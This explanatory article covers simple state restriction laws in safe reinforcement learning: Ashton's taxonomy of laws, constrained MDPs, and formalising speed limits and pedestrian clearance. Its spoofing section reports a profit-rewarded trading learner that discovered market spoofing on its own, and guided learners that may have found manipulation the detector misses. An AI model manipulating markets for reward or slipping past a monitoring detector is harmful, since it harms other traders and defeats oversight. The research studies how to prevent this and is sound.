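# Simple state restriction laws in safe reinforcement learning: speed limits, pedestrian avoidance and when the learner is the cause

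## What a simple state restriction law is

A simple state restriction law forbids a condition of the world, such as a car travelling above 30 miles per hour in a town, however that condition came about. The term comes from safe reinforcement learning, in which researchers train software by trial and error while trying to keep it within limits, both during training and in use. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2021) sorts laws into six types according to what a learning system would need in order to obey them. It lists simple state restrictions first, as the simplest type and the one on which safe reinforcement learning had concentrated.

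The two versions of the definition, one in a December 2020 preprint and one in the published paper, differ on who or what must cause the forbidden condition. Both use reinforcement learning terms.

### A car learning to drive in a 30 mph zone

Suppose a program is learning to drive a car through a town with a 30 mph limit. The program is the *learner*, which many papers call the "agent". Reinforcement learning divides time into steps, here one second each. The *state* is the condition of the world at one step, as far as anyone can measure it. Here it includes the car's speed and position, the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and whether the road is wet. The *action* is what the learner chooses at that step, such as braking or pressing the accelerator.

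The same action can lead to different next states. If the learner presses lightly on the accelerator at 29 mph, the car might have a 0.8 probability of doing 30 mph a second later and a 0.2 probability of doing 31, because the engine responds unevenly. These are *transition probabilities*, written $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The standard model assumes that this chance depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means in the names below.

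A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the learner's rule for picking an action in each state. It can be probabilistic. For example, a half-trained car at 31 mph might brake nine times out of ten and otherwise carry on. Training changes the policy to collect more *reward*, a number that the designers attach to each step, such as one point for every ten metres of progress. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less in that total. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

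Nothing in that model mentions the speed limit, and a car that earns points by the metre has every reason to break it. The designers could take points off for speeding, but then they have to guess a price. If it is too low, the car speeds whenever speeding pays. If it is too high, the car may hardly move. The usual alternative is to keep a separate account. A *cost* is a second number, which the designers charge at each step, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give entry into an unsafe state as an example of what it can record. For the car, the *unsafe set* contains every state with a speed $v(s)$ above 30, and the cost is 1 inside the set and 0 outside it:

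$$S_{\text{unsafe}} = \{\, s : v(s) > 30 \,\}, \qquad c(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The learner must now earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays at or below a *cost limit*, $b_c$. This is a constrained Markov decision process, the standard model of the field, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) still uses it in the usual form:

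$$\text{maximise } \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \big] \quad \text{while} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots \big] \le b_c .$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that the policy $\pi$ would produce. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a "state constraint" in which the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. With this cost, the second sum is a discounted count of the steps the learner spends in unsafe states.

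The discount fits a speed limit badly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten seconds of speeding at the start of a trip add up to a cost of about 9.6. Ten seconds of speeding 500 seconds into the trip add up to only about 0.06, although the offence is the same. Many training tasks set the limit on an undiscounted sum over one episode (a complete run from start to finish), as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* notes. A designer has to state the limit on the same scale as the sum it caps.

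The averaging departs further from the law. A car that keeps to 30 mph on nine trips out of ten and speeds for 100 seconds on the tenth has an expected undiscounted cost of 10 per trip, the same as a car that speeds for ten seconds on every trip. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes of the model as a whole that a cap on expected cost is weaker than a requirement that the condition hold at every step. The *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984*, the British statute behind the 30 mph example, does not allow drivers a set number of seconds of speeding per trip.

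### Six types of law

Ashton builds the taxonomy on the difference between states and actions. A state is a measurable property of the environment that holds for a whole time step. An action comes from the learner alone, is voluntary and takes no time, so no state records an action in progress. On this division, travelling at 31 mph is a state and pressing the accelerator is an action, though most drivers would call speeding something they do. Ashton's slides for a workshop talk, *What Criminal and civil law tells about Safe RL techniques* (2021), put the main types in everyday words: "Don't reach this state", "Don't act (behave) like that", "Don't cause this state", "Don't intend to do that", and any mix of them.

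| Type of law | What it forbids | Example | Vocabulary needed to write it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple state restriction | being in a state | driving above 30 mph in a town | none of the four kinds |
| Caused state restriction | bringing a state about | a trading algorithm creating a disorderly market | causal; perhaps temporal and probabilistic |
| Action sequence | behaving in a certain way | dangerous driving | temporal |
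| Mixed state and action | reaching a state through certain behaviour | causing death by careless driving | temporal; perhaps more |
| Inchoate | behaviour that may lead to a forbidden state | attempted murder | temporal, probabilistic and causal; perhaps intent |
| Intent | acting with a certain aim or state of mind | placing market orders with intent to cancel them | all four |

The last column condenses a table in which Ashton sets out what a formal language must be able to express before a machine can read each type of law. Temporal vocabulary covers words like "always", "until" and "next". Probabilistic vocabulary covers consequences that were foreseeable, whether or not they happened. The other two kinds cover causing and intending. Only the row for simple state restrictions is blank, because a simple algebraic expression such as $v \le 30$ is enough. Although "never exceed 30" contains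 a temporal word, a checker can test each second without storing earlier ones, which is presumably why Ashton leaves the row blank. A companion table lists what a judge of breaches would need, such as a record of past actions or a way of reasoning about causes. There the simple state row has a single "maybe", while every other row has at least one "yes".

A caused state restriction also depends on what caused the state. For example, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Requirements for algorithmic trading* (2018) oblige firms to keep controls that stop their trading systems from working in a way that may create or contribute to a disorderly market. Markets can become disorderly whatever a given algorithm does, so on Ashton's account a breach requires both that disorder occurs and that the learner's actions foreseeably caused it. The real rule is somewhat wider because of the word "may",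 and it binds the firm rather than the learner. A learner that cannot distinguish the disorder it causes from the disorder others cause will learn inefficiently. Ashton notes in a footnote that the law generally prohibits causing death, not death itself.

The two driving offences in the table differ in whether the driving must cause harm. Under the provisions on *Driving offences* that Parliament passed in 1991, a person drives dangerously if his driving falls far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and if the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Nobody has to be hurt. *Causing death by careless, or inconsiderate, driving* requires a death as well as bad driving. Ashton also cites causing death by reckless driving, which causing death by *dangerous* driving replaced in the *Road Traffic Act 1988* in July 1992.

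A person can commit an inchoate offence without the forbidden state ever occurring. Attempted murder, for example, does not require a death. Intent offences depend on what the accused intended, so two traders can place and cancel identical orders and only one of them may be guilty of "spoofing", the practice in the last row of the table.

A law's type can depend on how the state is defined. Ashton observes that an action sequence law becomes a simple state restriction if the designer adds a variable to the state that records whether the forbidden sequence has occurred. The car's state could include a flag for "has just cut in front of another vehicle", and the unsafe set would then include every state in which that flag is set. One flag only doubles the number of possible states, but twenty multiply it by about a million, so Ashton doubts that this method is efficient when there are many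 laws about conduct.

Simple laws can have exceptions. A solid line down the middle of the road generally bars overtaking, but passing a stationary vehicle that blocks the way may be lawful if it is safe. The learner can handle this exception as long as the state includes the blockage. The 30 mph limit also depends on location. An order that took effect in September 2023 changed the general limit on such roads in Wales to 20 mph, so a car doing 25 mph can be within the limit in England but over it in Wales. The unsafe set for a car that crosses the border must therefore account for its location as well as its speed.

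### The two definitions

In both versions, a rule is a state restriction law only if the learner has a particular relation to the forbidden state, but the required relation differs between them.

Ashton (2020), in the preprint of *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, gives two examples of simple state restriction laws, driving below 30 mph and not crashing into pedestrians. The condition for such a law is that the learner's actions necessarily cause the restricted state. Ashton takes this to be obvious for speed, but concedes that for pedestrians it is "desirable though maybe not strictly true". The published version keeps the speed limit but replaces the pedestrian example with a rule against flying a drone near an airport. It also weakens the condition, so that the learner need only be able to avoid the state through its actions.

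Pedestrians were a problem because a car cannot always avoid hitting them. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second and needs roughly 11 metres to stop, even with hard braking and no delay. If someone steps off the kerb five metres ahead, the car will hit them whatever the learner does, and the pedestrian is at least partly the cause. The weaker condition also runs into some difficulty here, because whether the learner "could avoid" a state depends on how far back one looks. The collision is unavoidable once the pedestrian steps out, but ten seconds earlier the learner could still have prevented it by slowing to 20 mph, a speed at which the car could just about have stopped in time. Engineers call the set of states from which a learner can still keep the rule the viability kernel. Ashton does not explain the change of example, but this difficulty may well be the reason for it.

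The drone example separates the two conditions more clearly. Around some British aerodromes, the restricted zone is a cylinder with a radius of two nautical miles and a height of 2,000 feet. In this example, a drone is hovering just outside such a zone, without permission to enter, and the wind has been rising for ten minutes. With a healthy battery and open ground below, the learner could land at any time, but it keeps hovering. Then a gust too strong for the motors carries the drone a hundred metres into the zone.

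Under the published wording, the drone plainly breached a simple state restriction, because it was in the zone and landing would have kept it out. Under the preprint's wording, the rule does not even qualify as a state restriction, because the wind can put a drone in the zone, as it did here. Continuing to hover in a rising wind may itself have been a cause of the breach, depending on the test for causation, which is a separate problem. But that would not satisfy the word "necessarily", because a gust without warning would have put the drone in the zone without any careless decision.

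The preprint's condition, that only the learner can produce the state, explains why a law of this type can ignore causes. If the state occurs, the learner must have caused it. But few states meet this condition. Even speed does not quite meet it, because a lorry that runs into the back of the car can push it from 29 mph to 33 mph.

The stricter condition also conflicts with another of Ashton's examples, which appears in both versions. Traditional constraints in safe reinforcement learning apply whether a drone flew itself over a volcano or the wind blew it there, because the aim is to keep it from being over the volcano at all. The preprint's condition would exclude this rule from simple state restriction laws, even though it is supposed to be a typical example. The published condition includes it, provided the drone had some way of staying clear. The published condition also fits the standard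 model much better, because the cost in that model depends on whether the drone is in the unsafe set, not on how it got there.

The change also moves the line between simple and caused state restrictions. Under the preprint's wording, the type of law depends on whether only the learner can produce the state or the state might have an outside source. Under the published wording, the same state, such as a drone's presence over a runway, can fall under either type of law, depending on what the lawmaker chose to forbid.

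### How the taxonomy compares with a lawyer's

Ashton describes the taxonomy as non-exhaustive and warns that it was written by a computer scientist without a legal practitioner. In the preprint, Ashton admits more bluntly to what critics regard as the main fault of this kind of work.

Lawyers classify crimes in ways that only partly overlap with this division. Pearson's *Elements of a crime*, a textbook chapter on English criminal law, describes three classes. Action crimes, such as lying on oath, consist of an act, whatever its consequences. Result crimes, such as murder, require an outcome, and the prosecution must prove that the defendant's act caused it. State of affairs crimes are offences of "being" rather than "doing", and they most closely resemble simple state restrictions.

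The chapter's example of a state of affairs crime is awkward for the published definition. In *R v Larsonneur* (1933), the authorities in Ireland arrested a Frenchwoman and sent her back to the United Kingdom in custody, where a court convicted her of being there without permission. Once in custody, she could not have stayed out, so an English court enforced a restriction on a state that the offender could not avoid at the time. Pearson notes that the decision drew much criticism and that a court today would probably be less strict. Ashton partly concedes the point in a footnote, writing that someone with no lawful option left can still break the law, though necessity may count in mitigation. Courts have not always required avoidability, so it is better understood as a condition on fair rules, or on rules worth giving to a learner.

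Some modern offences have no obvious place among the six types. In *Reassessing Actus Reus*, the criminal lawyer Ashworth (2023) lists seven kinds of offence that English legislation increasingly uses. Two of them, carrying a knife in public and belonging to a terrorist organisation, look like restrictions on states. Others punish people for failing to act, such as a banker who doesn't report a suspicious transaction. Ashton's slides allow for this with a one-line note that "Do" can replace "Don't", but the published taxonomy has no separate type for omissions.

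As worded, the laws themselves regulate what people do. The *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* makes it unlawful for a person "to drive" at more than 30 mph on a restricted road. The drone rule, in an article headed *Certain unmanned aircraft*, provides that without permission the operator must not "cause or permit" the flight and the remote pilot must not fly it. Ashton's short versions omit the person and keep the speed or the place. This loses little for a car, because a car doing 35 mph nearly always has somebody driving it at that speed. It loses more for the drone in the gust, because a court could debate at length whether the pilot flew the drone into the zone or the operator permitted it, and a cost that depends only on the drone's position does not capture that distinction.

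## Why most safe reinforcement learning research has targeted state restrictions

Ashton wrote in a position paper that safe reinforcement learning had concentrated on simple state restrictions because many physical safety constraints take that form, but gave no count of studies. Surveys of the field mostly support the claim, with two qualifications. Until about 2015, much of the work on "safety" dealt with low returns caused by bad luck and did not involve forbidden states. The standard model has also always let designers constrain actions as well as states, so the focus on states reflects researchers' choices.

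### What researchers have constrained

García and Fernández (2015) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety in this literature does not necessarily refer to physical issues. In many of the papers they cover, risk meant that a policy with a good average return could still do badly on a given run. They repeat an example from Heger (1994) in which no state is off limits and the learner chooses between two policies. One has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44 + 2\gamma$, while the other returns $310 + 2\gamma$ every time. A learner that maximizes expected return picks the first policy for one extra point, while a cautious learner picks the second.

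Their overview lists five papers that optimise the worst case, seven that trade return against risk, and only four that impose constraints. Forbidden states also appear outside the constrained group. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), for example, measured risk as the probability of entering an error state. Even so, it would have been hard in 2015 to show by counting papers that the whole field was about state restrictions.

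Kushwaha and colleagues note that constraints have since become the usual approach, and Ashton's claim is best read as a claim about constraints. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) write that many applications have both states that a robot must not visit and actions that it must not take. They also collect five definitions of safety. In one, from Hans and colleagues, people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state. Another, from Moldovan and Abbeel, requires that the agent can always return to the states it has visited.

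The standard mathematical formulation is no better suited to restricting states either, because its cost $c(s,a)$ depends on both state and action. A designer can penalise braking too hard as easily as going too fast. Of the 46 entries of representative work that Wachi and colleagues list, only eight use a formulation with an explicit set of unsafe states, while the other 38 use $c(s,a)$. This tally is weak evidence against Ashton, because a designer can turn any unsafe set into such a cost by ignoring the action, so the formulation tells us little about what the 38 penalise.

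Benchmarks are better evidence, since a working benchmark needs an exact formula for every cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) has eight simulated robot tasks and defines cost in the usual way, as a function of states and actions. Yet its cost formulas use only facts about the state, such as the robot's speed, its body height and whether it is touching a hazard. Two of the tasks also discourage large motor commands, which are actions, but they do so by reducing the reward. One of these two tasks requires a six-legged robot to walk with certain feet off the ground. This is a rule about how to walk, but the benchmark still expresses it as a state restriction by adding a cost at every time step when a restricted foot touches the floor.

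These benchmarks overlap. Tomilin and colleagues took their navigation and speed tasks from an earlier benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium. Tests of the training method *SB-TRPO* (2025) also use hazards and speed limits from Safety-Gymnasium. A few early design decisions may therefore account for much of the apparent agreement among them.

The examples that Kushwaha and colleagues collect come from a wider range of fields. They list six kinds of limit that must hold at every moment. Four restrict states (distance to other road users, altitude, voltage and pressure), and two restrict what the learner does (motor torque and the dose of a drug or of radiation). They also give six examples of failures whose probability a designer might cap, including falls, bankruptcies and blackouts, and all six are states. Most of the examples therefore concern states, but a checker can test torque and dose limits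 one step at a time, just as it can test speed limits. "Rules that can be checked one step at a time" may describe the field's focus slightly better than "rules about states".

Safety training for language models is a large exception. Wachi and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for balancing the helpfulness of a model's answers against their harmfulness. The learner's action is the text it writes, and the cost depends on how harmful that text is. The restriction is therefore on the learner's own output, though the text written so far could also be called a state, because the model adds to it piece by piece. A car, by contrast, can end up touching a pedestrian because of what the pedestrian did.

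### Reasons for the focus

Ashton attributes the focus on state restrictions to physical safety and short formulas, and Wachi and colleagues explain why additive costs are popular. The other reasons below are inferences from how the models and benchmarks work.

Physical harm depends on the state a system is in. A car injures a pedestrian when both are in the same place at the same time, and a reactor bursts when its pressure is too high. Control inputs matter only because of the states they lead to. Even a dose limit exists because of the drug's effect on the patient's condition, and the designer restricts the dose because it is the last thing the learner controls.

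A state restriction is also easy to write down. Kushwaha and colleagues give the pressure rule as $p_t \le p_{\max}$ and the altitude rule as $z_{\min} \le z_t \le z_{\max}$, where $t$ is the time step. Two engineers who agree on the limits will agree on every breach, but they could still disagree about whether a manoeuvre counted as dangerous driving. Wachi and colleagues' theoretical framework covers numerical constraints and excludes rules written in formal logic or ordinary language.

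State restrictions such as speed limits also avoid the need for a memory of past events. A standard policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Suppose a car must stop at a stop sign before it enters a junction, and the state contains only the car's speed and position. A car that stopped and a car that rolled straight through can both enter the junction at 5 mph, in the same state. If the designer penalizes only the second car, the learner gets a penalty on some trips and not on others, and it can't tell why from the state. Ashton concludes that a learner under most kinds of law needs a record of past states and actions.

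The cost of a state restriction also accumulates in the same way as reward. Let $V_r^\pi$ be the expected discounted total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $V_c^\pi$ its expected discounted total cost. If both totals use the same discount factor, then for any price $\lambda$ per unit of cost,

$$V_{r-\lambda c}^{\pi} = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda V_c^{\pi}.$$

With $\lambda = 5$, for example, a policy that earns a total reward of 100 and has a total cost of 3 is worth 85. A designer can therefore subtract $\lambda c$ from the reward at each step and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Wachi and colleagues give this close fit with reward as a reason why expected total cost is so popular. Finding the right $\lambda$ is harder, but the algorithms already exist. The same subtraction works for a cost on actions, so it explains why researchers prefer step-by-step costs but not why they prefer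 to restrict states. It does not work directly for a rule that only a whole sequence of steps can break.

Checking a state restriction in a simulator also takes almost no extra computation, because the physics engine already calculates positions, speeds and contacts. Tomilin and colleagues ran eight algorithms on eight tasks at the easiest level of their benchmark, with ten runs of 500 million steps for each pairing. That comes to about 320 billion steps, each of which had to be scored for safety. A panel of lawyers could not have judged that many steps, and a program that imitated the lawyers would first have needed a large set of labelled examples.

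Finally, the physical danger of a state doesn't depend on who caused it, so the designer can leave causes out. Ashton's drone over the volcano is in danger whether it flew there or was blown there. Ignoring causes may even be useful, because a learner that is penalized for being blown off course has a reason to keep its distance on windy days. A simulator reading is enough to check whether the learner is in a forbidden state, but a rule against *causing* that state also requires someone to work out what would have happened if the learner had acted differently. Ashton thinks the learner needs a causal model of its environment for that.

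### Methods that handle sequences

Ashton cites several researchers who were already expressing richer rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example "always avoid region X unless Y happens". *RECREG* (2026) applies shielding, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, to "regular" safety properties. These are rules about sequences that a machine with a small, fixed memory can check.

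Most of these methods turn the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps a limited record of the past by updating its setting at each step. For the stop sign, three settings are enough: "has not stopped", "has stopped" and "violated". The automaton starts in the first setting and moves to the second if the car halts at the line. If the car enters the junction without having stopped there, the automaton moves to "violated". The designer adds the current setting to the learner's state. As with Ashton's added variable, the rule becomes a simple state restriction, under which the learner must stay out of every state marked "violated". Logic-based methods therefore widen the range of rules that a learner can follow, but they often do so by converting those rules into state restrictions.

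Techniques using this kind of logic also usually consider only labels on states, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) note in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. Neufeld's earlier system detected violations from such labels, according to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). If the rule is that any fence must be white, for instance, a state labelled "fence" and "red fence" counts as a violation. The learner estimated future violations and future reward separately, and used reward only to choose among the actions with the fewest expected violations.

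The 2024 paper lets the automaton read the learner's action as well as the state labels. A restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars, is a set of logical formulas with a reward attached to each. In the original version the learner earned points for complying. Neufeld and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a merchant who gathers goods and carries them to market. The merchant gets 50 points for collecting an item and 100 for delivering it, and a rule forbids cutting wood. Suppose the merchant also earns $r$ points for every step without a breach. The wood is worth 50 points at once and another 100 six steps later, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ obedience pays only if

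$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6 \approx 103.$$

But the merchant can also stay in a bandit area, trying and failing to escape, and collect $r$ at every step for breaking no rule. Completing the journey earns more than staying only if $r$ is below about 60. No value of $r$ satisfies both conditions.

Neufeld and colleagues penalize violations instead, so that loitering earns no reward. In one test, the merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to drop its goods when bandits attack there. Because dropping the goods is an action, they could not have written the second rule precisely with state labels alone. The trained merchant dropped its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and then went around the second, although the route through it offered more to collect. In another test, wood-cutting was forbidden unless the merchant had no wood yet, and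 it cut wood only once.

These demonstrations use a small grid and penalties that the researchers tuned by trial and error. Their follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), says that such tuning makes it hard to enforce norms when some take priority over others, and it turns each norm into a separate objective. Still, the experiments show that reinforcement learning itself does not rule out laws about conduct.

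### Spoofing, a rule that the focus leaves out

A breach of the rule against market spoofing, unlike a breach of a speed limit, depends on a sequence of actions and the purpose behind it. A spoofer might buy some shares and then place several orders to buy more just below the market price. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells at the higher price and cancels the orders, which were never meant to go through. Each action is lawful by itself, but the US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

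Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether a learner rewarded only for profit would discover spoofing, and whether training could prevent it. The experiments used a simulated stock market with about a thousand other traders. Ten of these were high-frequency traders that watched the list of open orders, which made them the natural victims.

Byrd first had to build a detector because nobody could write spoofing as a formula. A hand-coded spoofer traded in the market, and Byrd cut every trader's record into blocks of 20 actions. This produced about 2.6 million blocks, 3.2% of them from the spoofer. A neural network learned to score each block from 0 to 1, using only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. It made 37 errors on roughly 520,000 blocks held out from training. This low error rate is less impressive because all the positive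 examples came from variants of one program.

Byrd then used the detector in two ways. One method shrinks the reward for a profitable sale according to the detector's score, so that a \$1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counts as \$100. The other method works before the learner chooses an action. It adds each possible action to the recent history, runs the detector and scales down the action's estimated value. As printed, the formula for the second method discourages a suspicious action only if its estimated value is positive, because scaling down a negative value brings it closer to zero and so raises it.

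| Trader | Average profit per simulated day | Average detector score | Average result for the order-watching traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | \$517 | 0.000 | –\$1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing strategy | \$48,627 | 0.842 | –\$158,853 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | \$405 | 0.000 | –\$1,776 |
| Learner with all actions | \$61,764 | 0.755 | –\$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | \$19,987 | 0.072 | –\$86,130 |
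| Learner with rescored actions | \$21,871 | 0.043 | –\$83,964 |

(The last column leaves out the fastest of these traders, which Byrd reports separately.)

The learner that could take all actions found spoofing without encouragement and made more money from it than the hand-written spoofing strategy did. Both forms of guidance cut the detector's score by a factor of ten or more and left about a third of the profit. This is good evidence that a learner can pick up an unlawful pattern by accident, at least in simulation, and that a learned detector can change the learner's behavior.

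The result is weaker evidence that the guided learners stopped spoofing, because Byrd equates spoofing with a high detector score, and the detector measures patterns of orders, not purposes. It is doubtful whether the first learner broke the law, since the US regulator has said that merely reckless trading does not count as spoofing. The guided learners' profits were also oddly high. They earned about forty times as much as the honest strategy, and the order-watching traders lost about fifty times as much to them as to that strategy. Byrd attributes the extra profit to a wider choice of actions, but the learners may have found a milder form of manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd accepts that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

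## Writing a physical safety rule as a condition on the state

Unlike spoofing, a speed limit can easily be written as a formula, such as $v \le 30$. But that formula leaves out much of what a court would consider. The limit varies by road, and a speed that is lawful in sunshine may be unlawful in fog. A designer who wants a learner to follow the real rule has to settle such points before training, and most of them are questions of law or physics.

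### From legal text to formula

Some of the most detailed published examples come from German traffic law. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extract rules from statutes and court decisions and restate them in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can check them. Only then do they define the measurements and write the formulas. With a few additions for a learner, the procedure runs as follows:

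1. Read the legal text together with the court decisions that interpret it.
2. Decide whether it forbids a state at all.
3. Name the variables, and check that sensors or maps can supply them.
4. Set the threshold.
5. Add the context in which the rule applies, such as the type of road.
6. Add a margin for sensor error.
7. List the exceptions, and any other rules that could conflict with this one.

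The result nearly always has the same shape. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, write each law as "when $p$, then $q$", where $p$ is the situation that triggers the law and $q$ is what must then be true. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, also collect the exceptions, $e$, and add "and not $e$" to the trigger. If $p$, $q$ and $e$ all depend only on the current state, the unsafe set is

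$$S_{\text{unsafe}} = \{\, s : p(s) \text{ and not } e(s) \text{ and not } q(s) \,\}.$$

Many legal sentences do not have this form. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, collected twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One is a plain state restriction: neither the body of a vehicle nor its cargo may stick out over a solid centre line. Another restricts an action by forbidding drivers to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. A few forbid nothing. Under one of these, pedestrians may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

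Naming the variables can go wrong even with ordinary nouns. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022) used more than 600 terms to formalise 111 German rules for motorway driving. They assumed that a car's sensors could recognise about half of these terms directly, including "vehicle". But engineers may have trained the sensors' software to recognise fewer kinds of object than a lawyer would call vehicles, and the car might then break the law near a rail vehicle. Westhofen and colleagues call this mismatch between the legal and the system's reading of a term the congruence problem.

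### A speed limit

A speed limit applies all the time, so the trigger $p$ is always true and only $q$ has to be defined. The simplest version is $v(s) \le L(x(s))$, where $x(s)$ is the car's position and $L$ is the limit there. The values of $L$ can come from a map, as in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022), where every road segment has its own maximum speed. A car that straddles two lanes with different limits has two values of $L$, and Maierhofer and colleagues use the lower one.

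Their motorway rule has four such limits, and a vehicle must keep all of them, so in practice the lowest one binds:

$$v(s) \le \min\{\, v_{\text{lane}},\; v_{\text{type}},\; v_{\text{view}},\; v_{\text{brake}} \,\}.$$

The lane limit, $v_{\text{lane}}$, is the one on the signs. The type limit, $v_{\text{type}}$, depends on the vehicle and is 80 km/h for a lorry. The view limit, $v_{\text{view}}$, is the highest speed from which the vehicle could stop within the distance its sensors cover, so it falls in fog. The braking limit, $v_{\text{brake}}$, makes the vehicle slow down in good time for a lower limit ahead. If braking harder than 2 m/s² counts as abrupt, a car that is 200 metres from a 100 km/h sign must already be down to about 143 km/h. (This ignores a further cap on how suddenly the braking may begin.)

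The last two limits matter most on the parts of the German motorway network that have no posted limit. In tests on recorded traffic, Maierhofer and colleagues set both at 180 km/h, so on these stretches their rule allowed cars to drive at up to 180 km/h and lorries at up to 80 km/h.

They checked this rule and seven others against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each lasting several seconds. Fewer than 78% of the vehicles obeyed the speed rule. Since few drivers exceed 180 km/h, most of the violations were probably of posted limits or the limit for lorries. The figure does not show how serious the violations were, because a lorry at 81 km/h counts the same as a car at 200 km/h.

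The speed rule also has no margin for sensor error. Maierhofer and colleagues do use a margin elsewhere, counting a vehicle as stationary if its measured speed is within 0.01 m/s of zero. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, reuses this test with a margin ten times as wide.

Whether the margin for measurement error goes below or above a speed limit depends on the purpose. Suppose the limit is 30 mph and the speedometer can be wrong by 1 mph either way. The learner has to keep the reading at or below 29 to be sure of obeying the limit, while an investigator needs a reading above 31 to be sure the car was speeding. If the reading is between these thresholds, the car may or may not have been speeding. Westhofen and colleagues deal with vague legal words in much the same way. They write one version of a rule to detect certain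 compliance and another to detect certain breach, and some cases fall under neither.

### Duties without a number

Some speed laws contain no threshold. California's basic speed law (Vehicle Code section 22350) forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. Germany has a similar rule alongside its numerical limits. Section 3(1) of its road traffic regulations requires drivers to go slowly enough to keep constant control of the vehicle.

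Researchers have treated the German sentence in three ways. The weakest treatment is in *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), which replaces vague phrases about control with something like "speed less than the maximum speed limit". This makes the duty redundant, because a car doing 100 km/h on ice would then comply wherever the limit is 100. Maierhofer and colleagues cite § 3(1) among the sources of their four-part rule, whose view limit captures part of its meaning. Esterle and colleagues read loss of control as a matter of physics: it happens when the tyres can't supply the force that a manoeuvre needs. They leave this to the car's control software, but a designer could also write it as a state restriction. On a flat bend of radius $R$, with tyre grip $\mu$ and gravitational acceleration $g$, the car stays on its path only if

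$$\frac{v^2}{R} \le \mu g.$$

For a bend with a radius of 100 metres, this gives about 26 m/s (59 mph) with a grip of 0.7, and about 14 m/s (31 mph) with a grip of 0.2, which is typical of packed snow. The threshold is now a function of the state. But the formula only identifies speeds that are certainly too high. For example, a driver doing 55 mph round that bend on a dry day, past a school at closing time, has control of the car but is not driving reasonably.

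When a law gives no number, a court sometimes supplies one. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle, which a court interpreted as 10 km/h faster for lorries. Esterle and colleagues found no other figure, so they applied this one to cars too. They found no usable value for "dense traffic", which suspends the ban on passing on the right, so they defined it as eight or more other vehicles within 20 metres.

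These choices can change a rule a great deal. The safe distance that German law requires depends on how hard each vehicle can brake and how fast the follower reacts. With the braking values and 0.3-second reaction time that Maierhofer and colleagues use, a car at 130 km/h needs a gap of about 14 metres behind another car at the same speed. Esterle and colleagues formalise the same sentence of the regulation but allow a reaction time of one second, which would increase the gap to about 39 metres.

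### Touching a pedestrian, or coming too close

Both teams worked on motorway-type roads and had no need of rules about pedestrians. Their methods still apply. Let $d(s)$ be the gap between the car's outline and the nearest pedestrian. A designer can forbid contact or require a minimum clearance $d_{\min}$:

$$S_{\text{contact}} = \{\, s : d(s) = 0 \,\}, \qquad S_{\text{clearance}} = \{\, s : d(s) < d_{\min} \,\}.$$

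Lin and colleagues define forbidden states for all obstacles in the first way, as those in which the car and an obstacle occupy overlapping space. This contact condition has no arbitrary number, and it is close to what people most want to prevent. But it allows near misses, such as a car passing a child at 30 mph with five centimetres to spare. The learner also gets no cost in training until it hits someone, so it has little to learn from.

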